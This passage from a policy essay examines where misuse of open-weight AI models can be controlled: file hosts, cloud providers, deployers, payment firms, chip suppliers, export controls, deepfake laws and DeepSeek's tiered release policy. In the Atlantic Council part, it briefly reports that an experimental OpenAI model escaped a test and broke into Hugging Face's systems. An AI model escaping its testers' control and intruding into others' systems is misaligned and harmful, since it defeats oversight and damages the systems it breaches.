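| File host | The uploader, the files, the number of downloads | Display the restrictions, remove listed files, block identical copies | Altered or renamed copies, hosts abroad, direct file sharing |
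| Cloud provider | The customer, the payments, the amount of computing | Check identities, cut off a customer | Foreign providers, private hardware |
| App store or payment firm | The seller, the product's description, the sales | Refuse to carry or pay for listed products | Ordinary websites, other ways to pay, vague descriptions |
| Commercial deployer | Users' requests and the answers | Filter requests, keep records, file notices | Running the model privately |
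| Chip supplier | The first buyer and the quantity | Obtain a licence for sales, check where chips go | Resale, smuggling, older chips |

### File hosts

In August 2024 the AI company Runway deleted its widely used copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the file host Hugging Face. The Stanford Internet Observatory had reported in December 2023 finding more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse in a dataset that the model's developers had used for training. It had also recommended withdrawing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Transformer reports that people discovered after the model's release that it could generate such material itself.

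The model still circulates, as Transformer notes. Users uploaded a replacement to Hugging Face itself under a new account name, and many of the thousands of images, tools and adapted models that people had built on version 1.5 never depended on Runway's page. The deletion mainly inconvenienced people whose programs automatically downloaded the model from the old address, and they fixed the problem by entering the new one.

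A rule could have achieved more than Runway did, because a host can compute a short code from a file's contents and refuse any later upload that produces the same code. Websites already use similar methods to block known abuse images. But the code changes if anyone trains the model further or compresses it to run on a smaller computer. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. A regulator who wanted to remove Qwen would have to decide which of them still counted as Qwen, a problem similar to the one EPA had with carbon nanotubes.

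A US order has little force over foreign hosts such as ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face. People can also pass files directly to one another. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put them on a public file-sharing network.

File hosts are still useful for reaching people who want to comply. A host could copy a parent model's restrictions to the pages of its descendants and warn the accounts that had downloaded any of these models. For a rule like the one on the fictional Marlin 2, such a warning would be the easiest way to tell honest security testers that they now need permission.

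### Cloud providers and commercial deployers

A cloud provider that rents out a bare machine knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but it doesn't normally monitor what the customer's programs are doing. It couldn't easily tell whether a customer was running Marlin 2, let alone pointing it at a stranger's server. A rule could require the provider to check customers' identities and close any account an agency names. The Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers of US cloud firms in January 2024.

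Such checks matter most for the largest models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Few criminals have such hardware, so most who wanted to use these models would have to rent it. They could still avoid the checks by renting from a provider in a country without the rule, or by running a smaller model on a desktop computer.

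A company that builds an open-weight model into a product and runs it on its own servers is in a much better position to restrict how the model is used. It receives every request, as Anthropic does, and can filter traffic and cut off customers. If a firm sold a website-scanning service based on Marlin 2, the agency could require it to check that each customer owned the website. The firm has an address, an insurer and a reputation, and there are far fewer such firms than people with copies of the weights. Its position is like the paint manufacturer's, and a SNUR-like rule would work on it for much the same reasons.

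A deployer can restrict only its own customers, so an attacker whom the scanning service turns away can download the same weights and run them without a deployer.

### App stores, payment firms and chip suppliers

App stores and payment firms cannot see the model, but a business that sells access to it will usually need at least one of them. In May 2025 Civitai, a website where people share image models, banned models trained to imitate real people after pressure from the companies that processed its payments. No court or legislature had to act. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. The ban made the models harder to find, but most of the files still existed.

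Chip suppliers are the furthest from how a model is used. Nvidia can know who bought a processor, but the same processor can run a billing assistant or a hacking tool. A rule on chips therefore limits who can train and run large models, whatever they use them for. Amodei supports such controls for that reason, arguing that Chinese developers can't build models stronger than American ones without US chips, and that slowing them also indirectly reduces the danger from misuse of models that US law can't reach. He adds that smuggling is rampant. Chip controls may delay the next dangerous open model by months or years, but they won't affect new uses of models that already run on chips people own.

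### Export controls on published weights

Export controls, which Cremean (2026) describes as rules on moving goods, services, technology, information and money across borders, are the main US tool for keeping technology from foreigners. They are poorly suited to published weights because the export regulations generally exclude information that anyone can freely obtain. When the Biden administration wrote controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, it also left out models whose weights were public. The Trump administration abandoned those controls that May.

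Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Of the control points above, shipments of chips and unpublished weights are good candidates, because somebody identifiable has to hand them over. Access to a hosted service could also be controlled, although the June directive against Anthropic showed how awkward that can be. Once the weights are public, strangers can copy the file from one another, and officials have no similar opportunity to refuse a licence.

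Critics see drawbacks even in controls that would have some effect. A Just Security article argues that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check every customer's identity, and would do little about domestic misuse. A Tech Policy Press article warns that broad controls may push developers to other jurisdictions and leave officials knowing less about where models are going. Both objections are reasonable, but they apply less strongly to a narrow control on a few models before publication than to a general control on open weights.

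### The argument over banning Chinese models

In July 2026 the debate shifted from AI exports to imports. Officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and proposals included emergency economic powers, a ban on government use, compulsory disclosure and warning letters from regulators, according to an article in Just Security. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares the dispute to the early days of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

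Anthropic didn't sign. Some people accused it of wanting a ban that would protect its business, and Amodei replied that it had never advocated one. He thinks open weights may carry more risk than closed models, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he argues that banning US businesses from using them would do nothing to prevent cyberattacks or bioweapons attacks, since legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning them. He would instead restrict chips, stop companies from training models on a rival's answers on an industrial scale, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

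The Next Web made the same objection more generally, arguing that restricting one kind of capable model takes it away only from people who follow the rules. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* adds that the June shutdown of Anthropic's models helped Chinese developers of open-weight models.

Supporters of a ban could reply that it would drive a model out of ordinary commerce, even if copies survived. MacCarthy, who wants the federal safety review to cover open-weight models, notes that US startups and larger businesses widely use Chinese ones. If a ban made banks, hospitals and software firms drop these models, fewer products would be built on them and less money would go into improving them. A determined attacker would keep a copy, but most people use whatever model comes with the software they buy.

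The two sides are mostly talking about different users. Amodei is right about the attacker, but a rule on new uses would also apply to businesses like the debt collector, which has lawyers and would probably obey. A ban on the whole model treats the debt collector and a hospital's billing office the same way, even though only the debt collector has started a worrying use. A restriction on that use, enforced against commercial deployers, would stop the debt collector without affecting the hospital.

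A ban would also be hard to define. The Atlantic Council asks how one would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a Chinese model that a US startup has improved, or a derivative that somebody later hosts in Europe. It also gives an example of what defenders could lose. After an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, so it did not have to send the evidence to anyone else.

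### Whether publishing weights is speech

In the United States, a rule against publishing weights would face a First Amendment objection that chemical manufacturers cannot raise. The First Amendment protects free speech, and courts have held that computer code can be speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online despite export rules. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

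The government can sometimes restrict code even when it is protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The order did little to restrict the public, because the program remained easy to find elsewhere.

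Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code in one respect, because programmers can read source code and learn from it, while nobody can read billions of numbers that way. But researchers share weights in order to study them, and language models mostly produce text. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building such protections into any licensing system anyway.

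Courts are most suspicious of speech restrictions that require permission before publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film board must decide quickly, go to court if it wants to forbid a film, and carry the burden of proof there. A significant new use notice (SNUN) works in almost the opposite way, since the company can't start the new use until EPA decides. An agency that copied this procedure for model weights would probably be sued.

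The government would have a decent reply based on *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), in which the Supreme Court didn't require those safeguards for a permit system that didn't depend on what speakers wanted to say. An agency that looked only at whether a model could break into a test network might argue that its decisions didn't depend on content either. The outcome is uncertain, so a sensible legislature would set short deadlines in case the government lost. Courts could also strike the system down for lack of due process, so *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) advises making clear when a developer becomes entitled to a licence. It also recommends that Congress exempt model licensing from notice and comment so that the rules can keep up with the technology, though that would remove one of the public's chances to object.

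Rules on use raise fewer of these problems. Paragraph 2 of the specimen rule for Marlin 2 forbids sending commands to someone else's computer without permission. This is conduct, and existing law already restricts much of it. A rule against asking Marlin 2 about a particular subject would be much closer to censorship.

### Sexual deepfake tools

Legislators have already had to deal with one widespread harmful use of released models. After Stable Diffusion's developers published its weights in August 2022, users trained it further to produce sexual images, including images of real people. Businesses then built "nudify" websites, where a customer uploads a photograph of a clothed woman and receives a fake nude.

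Making sexual deepfakes wasn't strictly a new use. An app called DeepNude did something similar in 2019, and copies continued to circulate after its creator withdrew it within days. The changes after 2022 were mostly in the quality, the cost and the number of people who could make them. Under the Fifth Circuit's definition, a SNUR for Stable Diffusion could have treated sexual deepfakes as a new use only if the agency looked at each model separately.

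Governments have responded with restrictions at three levels.

| | The act | The tool | The model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Publishing sexual deepfakes without consent has been a federal crime since May 2025 | California lets victims sue companies that knowingly support deepfake pornography services | No ban on general image models |
| United Kingdom | Sharing has been a specific offence since 2024, and making since February 2026 | The government promised a ban on nudification tools in December 2025 | The Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 contained an offence covering models adapted to make child abuse images |
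| European Union | Member states have until June 2027 to criminalise publishing them where serious harm is likely | In 2026 Parliament and the member states' governments both backed adding such systems to the AI Act's banned practices | No ban on general image models |

A ban on the act applies whichever model somebody used and wherever it came from. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act carries up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Police can enforce such a law because there is a victim and a picture, but there may be neither when somebody uses Marlin 2 to look for weaknesses in a server.

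The US law covers publishing an image or threatening to, while the UK also forbids making one. American legislators have less freedom to do that. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that people may privately possess obscene material at home. The judge let the other charges, including production and distribution, go ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal.

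Laws against the tool target businesses. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites under existing law on unfair competition and fake pornography. The sites had received 200 million visits in six months. By the middle of 2025, ten had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. In November 2025, the British regulator Ofcom fined a company that ran a nudify site £50,000 for failing to check users' ages, not for what the site produced.

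These cases reduced access to particular sites but made little difference to the supply of such tools. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress people in images. It estimated that the apps had been downloaded more than 700 million times in total, although many of the people who downloaded them may have wanted other features. Apple and Google removed dozens of the apps after hearing from the group, which suggests that the companies had not been checking their stores closely.

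California's law, AB 621, is the closest to a control-point rule. A company that supplies a deepfake pornography service, for example with hosting or payments, can be liable if it doesn't stop within 30 days of receiving notice. Notice from a victim or a prosecutor solves the problem that a payment firm doesn't know what its customers do. Chemical suppliers have a similar duty under section 721.5, but there is rarely a victim to notify them.

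Few legislators have tried to ban the models themselves, since the same image generator can also draw an advertisement or a birthday card. The British offence covers only things that somebody has made or adapted for producing child abuse images, and carries a maximum of five years in prison. It therefore covers a specially trained version but not the general model. This is a good solution where almost nobody has a legitimate reason to make the adapted version. It wouldn't be easy to apply to hacking, where a security firm and a criminal might train the same model in the same way.

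None of these laws does much about a person who makes such images on a home computer and never shares them. Legislators can accept that more easily when the main harm comes from sharing. They would be much less willing to accept it if the person were privately designing a virus.

### Why control moves to the decision to release

If every later control is partial, the developer's decision to publish is the last point at which one party can restrict use for everyone. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has described two ways to regulate that decision. A government could require staged release, where the developer gives access to gradually larger groups and studies the effects at each step. Or an agency could review and approve model licences before the developer publishes anything.

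Staged release suits new uses fairly well. A developer could host a model for six months, check the traffic for unexpected uses, and then decide whether to publish the weights. This review would miss uses that depend on further training, and users with something to hide would wait for the download. Customers of open models would also have to wait six months, which is a long time when models go out of date within a year.

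The decision to publish weights is hard because it has to cover every later use at once. EPA can approve a surfactant for detergents and decide on aerosols later, but a developer that publishes weights for hospitals also makes them available to extortionists. Amodei worries most about biology, where he thinks a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence takes years. The industry letter offers the more hopeful view that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei wants tests before release to settle the question, which is sensible, although tests can only measure dangers that somebody has thought to look for.

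### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that publishes most of its models under the MIT licence, posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, in which it reaffirmed its commitment to open weights and set out when it would withhold them. According to ChinaTechNews, hosting a model and publishing its weights now need separate approvals, so a model approved for the website may not be approved for download.

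According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek separately rates the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. A mediocre model with one dangerous capability can therefore still fall into a strict tier.

| Tier | How the model compares in that risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
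| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The usual assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but behind the leading closed ones | A "red-line" analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without server-side filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with the leading closed models or ahead of them | No release unless the red-line analysis shows a documented margin of safety; committee approval |

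The red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They describe unacceptable dangers by where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the committee has at least seven members, including managers, lawyers, and safety and product staff, and may invite outside experts.

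The tests without filters are the best part of the policy because they measure what people who download the model will have. 程 reports that for L2 models, DeepSeek also prioritizes protective measures that still work after release. The company will follow public reports and research about its published models and accept complaints, but it can use what it learns only to improve its next model.

The tiers have a flaw because they measure each model against its rivals. Suppose another developer carelessly publishes a model that can help with a serious attack on a power grid. A DeepSeek model that is slightly worse at this would now count as L1, and DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis. The company could answer that its model adds little once the other one is available, and Anthropic reasons the same way about jailbreaks. But a second model may be cheaper to run or easier to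 adapt, and a few developers who each compare themselves with the others could raise the limit step by step. DeepSeek plans to record both the added and the cumulative contribution of each model to a risk, which would help if it acts on the figures.

The policy also relies on licence terms that cover the listed dangers, according to 程. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek has used for R1 and later models, contains no such terms. Outsiders may have trouble checking the rest of the policy, because DeepSeek uses expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and, as ChinaTechNews points out, hasn't promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses.

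The news outlet 观察者网 reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, and it worked from copies that readers had saved. DeepSeek may have been correcting an error or reconsidering the policy. Until it posts a new version, nobody outside the company can be sure which rules apply to its next model.

### The Chinese government's position

DeepSeek chose its own policy, but Beijing could impose a different one. Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop companies from releasing weights, and infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source and, in the next of his four points, called for security and controllability. Webster reads this as a tension that the government hasn't yet resolved.

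He doubts that fear of dissidents would end the open releases, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and few individuals could afford to run the best models. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. British and American government testers judged that recent leading Chinese models lag significantly in offensive cyber abilities, which may explain why it hasn't happened yet.

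Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect the Chinese government to let companies publish basic models freely, review the security of frontier models and keep the most sensitive ones for domestic use. They see Beijing's support for open weights as a response to China's shortage of computing power. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, had warned that this support might not last. If Cheung and Wang are right, China would have a legal check on the release of weights, while the US framework still does not cover open models.

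### A release rule for the next model

An American agency that had learned from Marlin 2 might try to stop the same thing from happening with Marlin 3:

7. Nobody may publish the weights of a model that has passed the agency's break-in test without notifying the agency 60 days ahead. If the agency does not go to court within that time, the developer may publish.

The court deadline is modeled on *Freedman*. A slow agency loses by default, which is the opposite of what Congress chose for chemicals. The developer is easy to find and has a reason to comply, because it wants to sell products under its own name. Paragraph 7 would therefore be far easier to enforce than paragraph 2 is against an individual running the model on a laptop.

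It would also come too late for Marlin 2, because people would still have their copies. A hobbyist might train one of them until it passed the test, and she would then be the one who had to file. If she had never heard of the rule, the agency would probably find out when the model appeared online. A company in Shenzhen could publish an equally capable model without filing anything, unless its own government had a rule like paragraph 7.
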